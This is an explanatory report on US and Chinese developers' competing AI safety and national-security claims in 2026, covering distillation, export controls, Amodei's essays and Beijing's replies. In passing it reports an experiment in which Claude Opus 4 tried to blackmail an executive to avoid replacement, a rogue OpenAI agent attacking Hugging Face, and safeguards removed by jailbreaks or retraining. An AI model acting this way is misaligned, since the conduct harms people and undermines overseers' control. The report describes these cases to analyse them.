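# Competing AI safety claims by American and Chinese developers, and the effect of national-security framing on risk disclosure

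## What are American and Chinese AI developers accusing each other of?

Companies and officials in the United States and China accuse the other side of misusing AI, copying it, or exaggerating its dangers for gain. Most of these accusations appeared in one week of September 2026. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint advisory that Chinese developers had been extracting capabilities from American AI models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's Commerce Ministry dismissed this as groundless the next day and accused Washington of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, an American developer whose models the advisory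 listed among the targets, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The essay asked the whole industry to slow down and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. China's Foreign Ministry replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

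The argument is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A developer can keep such a model closed, running it on its own servers and selling access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models. It can instead release the model's weights, the numerical parameters produced by training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The choice affects safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Getting past a closed model's safeguards takes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it should refuse, whereas anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Reuters reported that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, told a Chinese AI forum in July 2026 that releasing weights is irreversible and that open-weight models' safeguards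 are easier to remove.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. Just Security describes it as a "student" model learning to replicate the behavior of a "teacher", at lower cost than training from scratch. Developers do this routinely, for instance to make a small, cheap version of their own large model. The dispute is about distilling another company's model against that company's terms of use. Two other terms also come up often. Export controls are government limits on selling goods abroad, here mainly American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks.

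### The companies and the governments

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Amodei is its chief executive. The advisory also lists Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as developers whose models Chinese companies allegedly copied.

On the Chinese side, DeepSeek shook stock markets in early 2025 with R1, a model that cost less to use than comparable American ones. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, third in the world in July 2026; by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). The startup Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM models, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. These companies compete largely through open models and low prices, as EFE's *China se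 opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026) noted.

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models, which American companies submit voluntarily. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also tests frontier models. It is outside both countries, although Britain is an American ally. Most of the Chinese government's statements in this dispute come from three ministries. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs answers foreign criticism at its regular press briefings. The Ministry of Commerce handles trade disputes and issues the threats of countermeasures. The Ministry of State Security is the intelligence and counter-intelligence service, and its minister, Chen Yixin, published his own warning about AI in September 2026.

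These accusations can't be attributed to America or China as a whole. The White House and the American developers agree that China is a rival but disagree, sometimes bitterly, about how to respond. In July, President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that leading American labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump dismissed the people who want to regulate AI and said that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there.

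DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked them about the advisory, and the published denials came from Chinese ministries. A ministry's denial is weak evidence about what a company's engineers did. Proof that Moonshot copied a model would also not show that any official ordered it, and the advisory alleges only that the Chinese government was probably aware.

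### Five claims that need different evidence

People on both sides conflate five claims about their rival: that its government will use AI to dominate or repress, that its models have weaker safeguards, that it steals, that its warnings are self-serving, and that it hides its failures. Any one of these could be true while the other four are false.

The claim about domination and repression is a forecast of what a state will do. In an earlier essay, from January 2026, Amodei called the Chinese government autocratic and said that it runs "a high-tech surveillance state". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which quoted the passage, also reported that he named AI companies as the next tier of risk. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules. Chinese officials make a matching charge about dominance. In its September statement, printed in translation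 in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of seeking "technological hegemony" and a monopoly on computing power. The evidence relevant to either charge is what each government already does with AI and with its control over chips: the surveillance systems it has bought, its military contracts, its trade rules, and the courts or laws that can stop it. This record can make the forecast more or less likely but cannot settle it, and whether a Chinese chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb is irrelevant to the forecast.

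Testers can check the claim that Chinese models have weaker safeguards by giving models from both countries the same harmful requests and jailbreaks and counting how often each model complies. The comparison is fair only if the models were released around the same time and the testers have the same kind of access to each. If the Chinese models in a test are open-weight and the American ones are closed, a gap may come from the decision to release the weights, which an American company could also make. Reuters cites industry observers who say that many Chinese labs lack the computing resources for extensive safety training, which is a reason to expect a gap, but testing is still needed to measure it.

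Debates about model safety often mix in a separate worry about where users' data goes. Samm Sacks, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins (not the White House adviser named Sacks), argued in Semafor that the safety question is "who owns and operates" the server on which a model runs. That is a good answer to the fear that data will flow to China, since an American company can run a Chinese open-weight model on American machines. It doesn't help with weak safeguards, which remain weak wherever the model runs. But stronger safeguards aren't better for every user. In July 2026, a rogue OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to contain the attack because the safeguards on closed American models were too strict for the job.

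"Stealing" covers several acts. The best-known accusation is about distillation. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that outsiders had tried to extract their models' capabilities in this way, and Anthropic put numbers on it: 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, by Lawfare's account. An accuser who wants to prove such a charge has to get through a series of steps:

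- show that the accounts were fraudulent or broke the terms of use;
- establish attribution, the judgement, with its grounds, of who was behind them;
- show that the outputs went into training a particular model;
- show that this amounts to theft in law, which is a further question from breach of contract.

A count of exchanges supports the first step but does not by itself establish the others. China's Commerce Ministry disputes the last step most directly. It calls distillation a neutral technique and says that American companies' own reports show extensive distillation of Chinese models. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute pointed out to the Associated Press that the agencies had made a narrower accusation, of unauthorized access to restricted capabilities, so showing that distillation is common does not answer it. She also called the allegations "still contested". The US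 Commerce Department is also investigating whether Chinese firms obtained advanced American chips illegally. That would breach export controls, and the evidence would be in shipping and cloud-computing records.

One charge is that American warnings are self-serving. China's Commerce Ministry said that the advisory ties the interests of individual companies to national security, and the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". They suspect regulatory capture, in which a company or industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. Amodei acknowledges in the essay that Anthropic's public argument for testing and rules has drawn this accusation. Evidence for or against it would include lobbying records, estimates of who would earn more under a proposed rule, and cases where a company backed a rule that cost it money. According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic have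 lobbied Washington against cheaper Chinese models on the ground that these could undermine their business. Such findings justify more care with what a company says about its competitors, but a warning that benefits the company can still be correct. The same applies to Beijing, which calls American warnings fearmongering and has an interest in keeping foreign markets open to Chinese models.

The last accusation is that the rival hides its failures. It concerns disclosure, which means telling the public, or only a government, about a model's risks or about an incident. The relevant evidence is system cards, incident reports, the delay between an incident and its publication, and outside investigations that find something a developer left out. This evidence is hard to use because it makes candid developers look worse. In his essay, Amodei discusses the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face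 and says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A reader who counts published incidents would conclude that American models misbehave more. But when a company has published none, there may have been none, nobody may have looked, or the company may have kept quiet. Outsiders need access to tell which is true. Chinese models must pass official safety and content reviews before release, but a review can inform the state without informing anyone else.

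### National-security framing

National-security framing means presenting an AI question mainly as a matter of protecting the state against a rival. Just Security, for example, argues that the reason for government action against distillation goes beyond theft from companies to keeping the extracted capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. In the 1990s, the international relations scholars Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, with colleagues, developed a theory of how such framing works and called the process securitization. A speaker with some authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something the audience values, such as the state. Securitization succeeds only if the audience accepts this, which gives the speaker room for measures that ordinary politics would not allow, including secrecy. The theory leaves open whether the threat is real, so saying that someone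 has securitized AI does not imply that they are wrong. Both the American and Chinese governments frame AI this way. In February 2025, after Vice President JD Vance warned against AI partnerships with authoritarian regimes, Beijing objected to stretching the concept of national security, as Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu* reported. Yet Chen, China's state security minister, wrote in September 2026 that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten the country's political, institutional and ideological security, and he gave Claude and GPT as examples of models that make it easier to find and weaponize software flaws.

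### Timeline

- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1.
- **February 2025:** Vance warns against working with authoritarian regimes on AI, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry objects.
- **25 June 2025:** Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025), in testimony to a House committee, recommends stronger export controls on computing resources.
- **February 2026:** OpenAI, Google and Anthropic report distillation campaigns against their models.
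- **23–24 April 2026:** A White House memo accuses mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Foreign Ministry calls the claims "utterly groundless" the next day, in CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026).
- **16 July 2026:** China signs the agreement that founds the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, as China's Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) records.
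- **July 2026:** US officials accuse Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raises the possibility of sanctions.
- **8–14 September 2026:** The US agencies publish their advisory, Amodei publishes his essay, and Beijing rejects both. On 14 September Chinese authorities release version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).
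- **September 2026:** Xi Jinping visits Washington. The White House takes steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, later welcomes.
- **16–17 November 2026:** The US Commerce Department announces new restrictions on China's access to high-end AI chips, and China's Commerce Ministry declares its "firm opposition", in The Business Times' *Trump lands in China for historic three-way meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026).
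- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen. Xi calls for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Reuters' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026).

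## Why do American developers call the Chinese government a leading AI threat?

OpenAI and Anthropic made this case in March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek released R1, in filings that responded to a White House request for advice on a national AI plan. OpenAI called DeepSeek state-subsidized and state-controlled. It warned that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could force the company to alter its models to cause harm, and that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand. It compared using DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure to buying equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer that the US government has kept out of American networks. Anthropic wrote more about what the models could do. It reported that R1 answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. It asked for tighter chip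 controls and for government testing of both foreign and American models.

Running DeepSeek's models on American servers addresses only OpenAI's worry about data and would not remove any hidden behavior trained into the weights. In later documents, Anthropic added repression and military power to its list of dangers.

In June 2025 Anthropic's head of policy told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party about an experiment on Claude Opus 4, then the company's most advanced model (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In some runs Claude tried to blackmail the executive. Clark said that models from every major lab behave similarly in tests, and said of this kind of risk that "we can manage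 it at home, but can't manage it in China".

Clark gave no evidence about how Chinese engineers handle such behavior. He pointed out that DeepSeek, unlike the American frontier labs, had published no policy for testing its models for dangerous capabilities, and that R1 rarely refused questions about biological weapons. But a company can publish a policy and still lose control of a model, and the model that attempted blackmail was Anthropic's. The claim is easier to defend if "we" means the US government, which can regulate Anthropic but not DeepSeek. On that reading, though, the claim applies to any foreign developer, including one in a friendly democracy.

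Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* followed in January 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he warned that AI itself might seize power, that autocratic states might use it for repression, and that individuals might use it to make biological weapons. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) made the argument in the most detail, through two scenarios. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops distillation, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it does neither, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and cheap Chinese AI spreads through much of the world. Anthropic wrote the scenarios to illustrate its policy and did not assign them probabilities. Neither considers the possibility that the United States keeps its lead and an American model causes the disaster, a danger that takes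 up much of Amodei's September essay.

In that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted action against smuggling and remote access to data centers abroad. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply, quotes his reasons. He argued that projects associated with the CCP would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", meaning the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In his view, even if these projects escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The claim that US companies are "carefully preventing" alignment risks is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which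 Amodei cites in the same essay as a reason to slow down.

### The argument in five steps

Put together, the companies' argument runs as follows:

1. Very powerful AI will give whoever has it first decisive military and economic power.
2. An authoritarian state with that power would use it for repression at home and coercion abroad.
3. If democracies have a lead, they can spend some of it on making AI safe.
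4. Advanced chips are the input that governments can best control.
5. The United States should therefore deny China advanced chips and regulate its own developers.

The first four steps are empirical claims, some of them about the future. The fifth is a policy recommendation, and it also depends on how much risk of conflict with China a person is willing to accept.

The claim about decisive power has the least support. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asserted in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Anthropic offers a more concrete example. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A government that had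 such a model first could have used those bugs to break into computers. This is good evidence for a temporary advantage in hacking, which is much less than military dominance. Bauschard objects that nobody has said what a lead consists of. A country could have the best model while its rival has more factory robots or better defenses against hacking, and a drone fleet needs minerals, factories and trained crews as well as software.

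The evidence that the Chinese government would misuse AI is much better, because it already does. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities. It also says that the Chinese military has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic plausibly argues that AI would make repression worse because it could do much of the watching for which surveillance states have always needed large numbers of people. China's record supports a forecast of harsher repression at home and of surveillance exports to other autocracies. It is weaker evidence of whether Beijing would use AI to attack democracies, since a government that represses its own people may still be cautious abroad.

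Anthropic argues that a lead gives American companies more time for safety. If Chinese labs are close behind, it says, American companies will feel pressure to release models sooner with less testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Aschenbrenner likewise wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety too." Anthropic gives no example of a company that tested a model for longer because China had fallen further behind. American companies also race each other. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei's November essay described the American frontier labs as rarely more than a few months apart. Google released its fourth Gemini 4 model since mid-October in the same month that Anthropic put off training its next model for at least six weeks. Anthropic could be two years ahead of Moonshot and still feel pressure from Google. A national lead therefore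 gives more time for safety only if American companies agree to use it that way or the government makes them. Amodei's September plan includes coordination among companies in democratic countries, but he concedes that some of it is legally difficult and needs government support. President Trump has shown little interest in using the lead this way. *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI as Cold War* (Chen, 2026) reports that he said "Whoever wins AI wins" the day after the essay appeared.

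Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites executives at Chinese labs who say that a shortage of chips is holding them back. Anthropic accepts these complaints as confirmation, but it suspects that Chinese officials who call the chip controls futile are trying to influence American policy. The executives also have an interest in influencing that policy, since they want to buy the chips.

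Chinese companies can also get around the controls. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. They can do this because American law covers selling chips but not renting time on them. Anthropic says the controls have been "incredibly successful" but that Chinese labs are only months behind, and it explains the small gap by pointing to these workarounds. This makes the claim of success hard to test, because Anthropic can credit the controls if Chinese labs fall behind and blame loopholes if they keep up. A fair test would be to close a loophole, such as renting chips abroad, and see whether the gap then widens.

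### Other dangers on Amodei's list

Amodei wrote in his January essay that his concern was not solely the CCP. He put it first among the actors who might use AI to seize or entrench power, but he also listed democracies with advanced AI, other autocracies with large data centers, and AI companies. He argued that democracies should use AI for their defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Anthropic similarly wrote in its May paper that it is concerned with "any powerful authoritarian political systems with access to frontier AI systems" and does not seek to undermine the interests of the Chinese people. Clark told Congress that AI is as much a proliferation problem as a contest between great powers, and that winning the race is "necessary but not sufficient".

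These qualifications affect the policies less than one might expect. Most of the measures in the May paper would hold China back or spread American technology. For American companies, Amodei has proposed outside evaluators, safety tests and, in November, a legal limit on how fast AI can help build its successors. He has said less about what would restrain an American government that controlled the most powerful models. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker that Amodei's November essay spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei's exception for methods that would make democracies resemble their adversaries is the right kind of principle, but it appears in an essay and has no binding force.

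The audience also matters. Clark was speaking at a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", and he told the committee that AI built in authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its engineers wanted. As evidence, he cited an Anthropic test in which R1, acting as a content moderator, followed known CCP restrictions. The test shows censorship in one company's model, but it doesn't show that all AI built in authoritarian countries would inescapably be authoritarian, particularly open-weight models, which anyone can retrain.

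### Americans who disagree

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disputes the part of this argument about chips. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure, and in July 2025 he told CNN that the Chinese military would avoid relying on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. Nvidia would earn more if it could sell freely to China, so he is no more neutral than Anthropic. His point about the military is reasonable, but a ban on chips can still matter because a civilian lab can train a model on American chips and then sell the model to the military.

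Others deny that the threat is real. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, calls it a performance by technology executives and officials who need to justify an unpopular program. It cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. That opposition might give someone a reason to exaggerate the threat, but the poll is not evidence about what the Chinese government does or intends.

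A third group also sees China as a threat but draws the opposite conclusion about regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against safety rules that Chinese dominance was the greatest single risk of AI. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that the argument "if we slow ourselves down, China will just jump ahead" was "absolutely correct", but then discussed how America might slow down and still stay ahead. He and Andreessen agree about the threat from China but disagree about how much the United States can slow down without falling behind.

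### The security dilemma

In international relations, a "security dilemma" arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second state arms in response, the first sees its fears confirmed, and both end up worse off than if neither had started, even if neither wants a war. Robert Jervis, who wrote the standard account in 1978, argued that the dilemma is worst when states can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending.

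AI fits the first of these conditions well. A model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Clark, recommending Claude to the American intelligence agencies, told Congress that it would strengthen both "defensive capabilities and offensive preparedness". In Anthropic's more optimistic scenario for 2028, the American lead keeps growing, China's AI companies are shut out of every market except a few autocracies, and an "overwhelming" advantage deters aggression and gives Washington leverage over Beijing. Anthropic presents this as protection for democracies, but a Chinese official could easily see it as a plan to subdue China.

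The Chinese reaction so far is consistent with the claim that American policy is speeding China up. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (KPBS, 2026) reports that the *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", and that a senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. But Beijing has reasons to say such things whether it is frightened or not, so this is only weak evidence. Better evidence would be Chinese budgets or chip programs that grew after each new control by more than Beijing had already planned.

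Bauschard worries that if Chinese leaders came to believe an American company was about to build a decisive technology, they might act before the lead became permanent, which he considers worse than a faster race. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or try to disrupt the American AI effort. The more American companies convince Beijing of the first step in their argument, that AI brings decisive power, the more reason they give it to strike early.

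The best reply is that China was already racing. Anthropic points out that Beijing's Made in China 2025 plan for industrial self-sufficiency and its national chipmaking fund both began years before the export controls. A spiral also requires a rival that can respond in kind. A country can respond to a rival's new missiles by building more of its own, but China can't quickly make up for chips it can't buy or make, and it remains far behind after years of heavy spending. On this view, forgoing the controls would have given Beijing better computers without reducing its ambitions.

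This reply is strong on chips. The controls probably did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency, though they may have made it more urgent, and so far they seem to have hindered Chinese labs more than spurred them. The reply is a much weaker answer to Bauschard, because a state that can't respond in chips can respond elsewhere, and this becomes more tempting the more firmly the controls hold. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, is an obvious place to do so. The reply is therefore more convincing for a modest lead that Beijing expects to narrow than for the large and growing lead that Anthropic recommends.

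### How much slowing can a lead pay for?

According to Bauschard, Amodei says developers in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over CCP-associated projects. In his November essay, Amodei put that lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average of about seven months from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress. Clark estimated the lead over R1 in 2025 at about six months, based on Anthropic's own tests.

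If American developers have a seven-month lead and both countries normally advance at the same speed, a year of every American developer working at half speed would produce six months of normal progress. American models would reach any given capability up to six months later. If Chinese labs kept their usual pace, they would make 12 months of progress and the lead would shrink to one month. The table also shows a lead of 13 months, which ChinaTalk takes from an estimate by IFP, a Washington think tank, of how far ahead American labs should be based on computing power alone, if Chinese labs did not use distillation.

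| Chinese pace during the year | Lead left, starting from 7 months | Lead left, starting from 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 month | 7 months |
| Down by a quarter | 4 months | 10 months |
| Down by half | 7 months | 13 months |

If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs might too, because they would have less to copy. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists riding in a leader's slipstream. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy methods that American labs have proved, and buy training data more cheaply a few months after American labs have paid full price for it. IFP estimates that distillation alone recovers about half of the 13-month gap. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American labs' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

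The better outcomes in the table are hard to combine, though, because Chinese labs slow down when American labs do only if they depend on American work. If the US government and American companies stop distillation, the American lead may grow towards 13 months, but Chinese labs will then work more independently and an American slowdown will affect them less. Anthropic says its new defenses may already have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them.

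Some safety measures don't slow development. If American companies keep building at full speed but test each finished model for six more months before release, Chinese labs have to learn from American models that are six months older. Customers wait longer for new models, but the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one could stay the same or widen. Less burdensome measures hardly affect the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would reduce that advantage by perhaps 1 or 2%.

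In November Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. If that delayed each generation of models by the full period, two generations would use up four to six months of a seven-month lead, and three would use up six to nine months. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Anthropic's own delay of at least six weeks doesn't reduce the American lead over China as long as another American company is equally far ahead, but it does set Anthropic back in its competition with Google and OpenAI.

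These figures are rough. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. IFP's estimate of the value of distillation rests on a few experiments. The table also assumes that both sides normally advance at the same speed, which may stop being true if AI comes to do most of the research, because the side with more chips could then pull away.

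Even so, American labs can slow down for only a few months without losing today's lead, or for longer if Chinese labs slow down too. Amodei wants more time than that. He wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gaining one extra year would take two years at half speed. If Chinese labs did not slow down, those two years would turn a seven-month lead into a five-month deficit and cut a 13-month lead to one month. American labs could therefore gain the extra year and stay ahead only if they started with a lead as long as the one Anthropic hopes for in 2028, or if Chinese labs slowed down too. Amodei accepts that a Chinese slowdown needs Beijing's agreement. "Global pacing will require cooperation with China", he wrote, in a passage that KPBS quotes.

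## How do Chinese developers and officials answer?

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay called for cooperation, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about it with his line on "fearmongering" and added that all parties should work together on AI. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, took this as a refusal of any coordinated slowdown, though Guo neither accepted nor refused one in the remarks the Associated Press quoted. The Commerce Ministry's statement of 9 September was directed at the American agencies' advisory on distillation. Trivium China describes a new Chinese argument that banning distillation would itself be an unfair trade practice.

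The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* sums up Beijing's position as a demand for an equal say in setting international AI standards. In the Associated Press report on the ministry's reply, Lizzi C. Lee asked what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power. Amodei's plan calls for both cooperation and restrictions, and it has no easy answer to Lee's question.

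### State media on Amodei's motives

The state press attacked Amodei's motives for writing the essay. In its editorial of 13 September, the *Global Times* called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The next day, its article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted his prediction that the measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Amodei says openly that he wants to slow China's progress, so the newspaper hardly had to infer that containment was a goal, but it had much less evidence for its claim that his motives were commercial.

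The article relied on three Chinese experts to criticize Amodei. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, said that Amodei contradicts himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to cut off its chips. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei and now directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, said that a company that presents AI as decisive for national security becomes "strategic infrastructure" and gains a higher valuation. But Liu also said that people should take AI's long-term risks seriously, so even this article did not treat the danger as invented. A blunter opinion piece in *China Daily* called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China.

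Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, thinks Chinese analysts underestimate how sincerely Americans like Amodei believe what they say. At a conference in Seoul in the summer of 2026, she explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese attendee who works closely with AI researchers: democracy is better than autocracy and AI will bring enormous power, so democracies should keep chips from China. The attendee found this almost too simple to be the real reason. According to Zhang, analysts in Beijing try to understand American executives through balance sheets and polls, and so miss their convictions and their quarrels with one another. Amodei could, of course, be both sincere and self-interested.

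### Liu Shengyu's post

The companies have said little. The best-known reply from inside one is a post by Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, on his personal WeChat account. Zhang dates it to 13 September; Korean reports say the 14th. Choi gives its title, roughly "I had no choice but to bury my talent in yesterday", in *앤스로픽, 핵무기 가진 히틀러" 中 딥시크 개발자 경고*. Liu worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 and writes kernels, the small programs that make a model's calculations run fast on a chip.

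Much of the post is about losing his craft. He expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months or a year. He keeps working on AI anyway because, if he slacked off or sabotaged a model's training, other companies' models would still improve and end his career. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote. Amodei made the same argument about countries when he said that China would jump ahead if America slowed down.

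Liu then described two possible futures. In one, which he called communism, AI makes everyone much better off. In the other, which he named after the dystopian video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few technology companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI. He asked readers to guess which would follow if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever. He wants developers to supply the best AI to everyone openly and cheaply, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do so. He wrote that control by Anthropic would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, though he admitted he was being dramatic. He said he had stayed at DeepSeek because it publishes its models, which might move the world a little further from the second future.

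This is a reasonable argument about concentrated power. Once a company has downloaded DeepSeek's weights, no developer, Chinese or American, can cut off its access or raise the price. But the argument doesn't answer concerns about misuse, because criminals can download the weights too. It also depends on DeepSeek continuing to publish its best models, which DeepSeek could stop doing at any time.

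On 15 September Liu added that the post was his personal view, not DeepSeek's position, and that he had not set out to write about how unlikable Anthropic is, according to SBS's *중 딥시크 개발자 "앤트로픽의 AI 장악은 히틀러의 원자탄 선점*. By 18 September DeepSeek had neither supported him nor asked him to take the post down, Zhang reports. The post drew more than 100,000 views in two days and sympathetic coverage, including from the state-owned outlet Yicai. Comments on forums used by Chinese engineers were overwhelmingly supportive.

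The post is good evidence that a skilled engineer at DeepSeek distrusts Anthropic and felt able to say so, and the reception suggests that many of his peers agree. But it is poor evidence about the company, because a kernel engineer may have no part in deciding which models DeepSeek releases, and his reasons for staying may differ from its reasons for publishing weights. The post also doesn't show whether DeepSeek tests its models for dangerous capabilities. Liu is not the only person there to worry in public. *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (Thorbecke, 2025) reports that Chen Deli, who represented the company at an event, warned of AI's "dangerous" effects on society.

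### Chen Yixin's article

State security minister Chen Yixin's article appeared on 13 September in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. The article does not mention Amodei's essay, and Bloomberg, in The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, found no sign that Chen had timed it as a reply. In Cowhig's translation, *2026* (2026), Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". He lists six risks, most of which resemble something American companies say about China. etnet's *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026) sets out the risks at length.

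| Risk in Chen's article | His examples | Closest American claim |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, generated text and bots that spread rumors | Clark's claim that AI from authoritarian countries carries authoritarian values |
| Cyberattacks | Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber | Anthropic's argument that an early lead in such models matters for hacking |
| Leaks | Chinese users who put sensitive data into foreign AI products | OpenAI's warning that DeepSeek must hand over user data on demand |
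| Monopoly | Trade blacklists, technology controls and closed models | Anthropic's case for chip controls, seen from the other side |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility | No close match |
| Warfare | AI in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran | Anthropic's claim that the Chinese military bought DeepSeek models for drone swarms |

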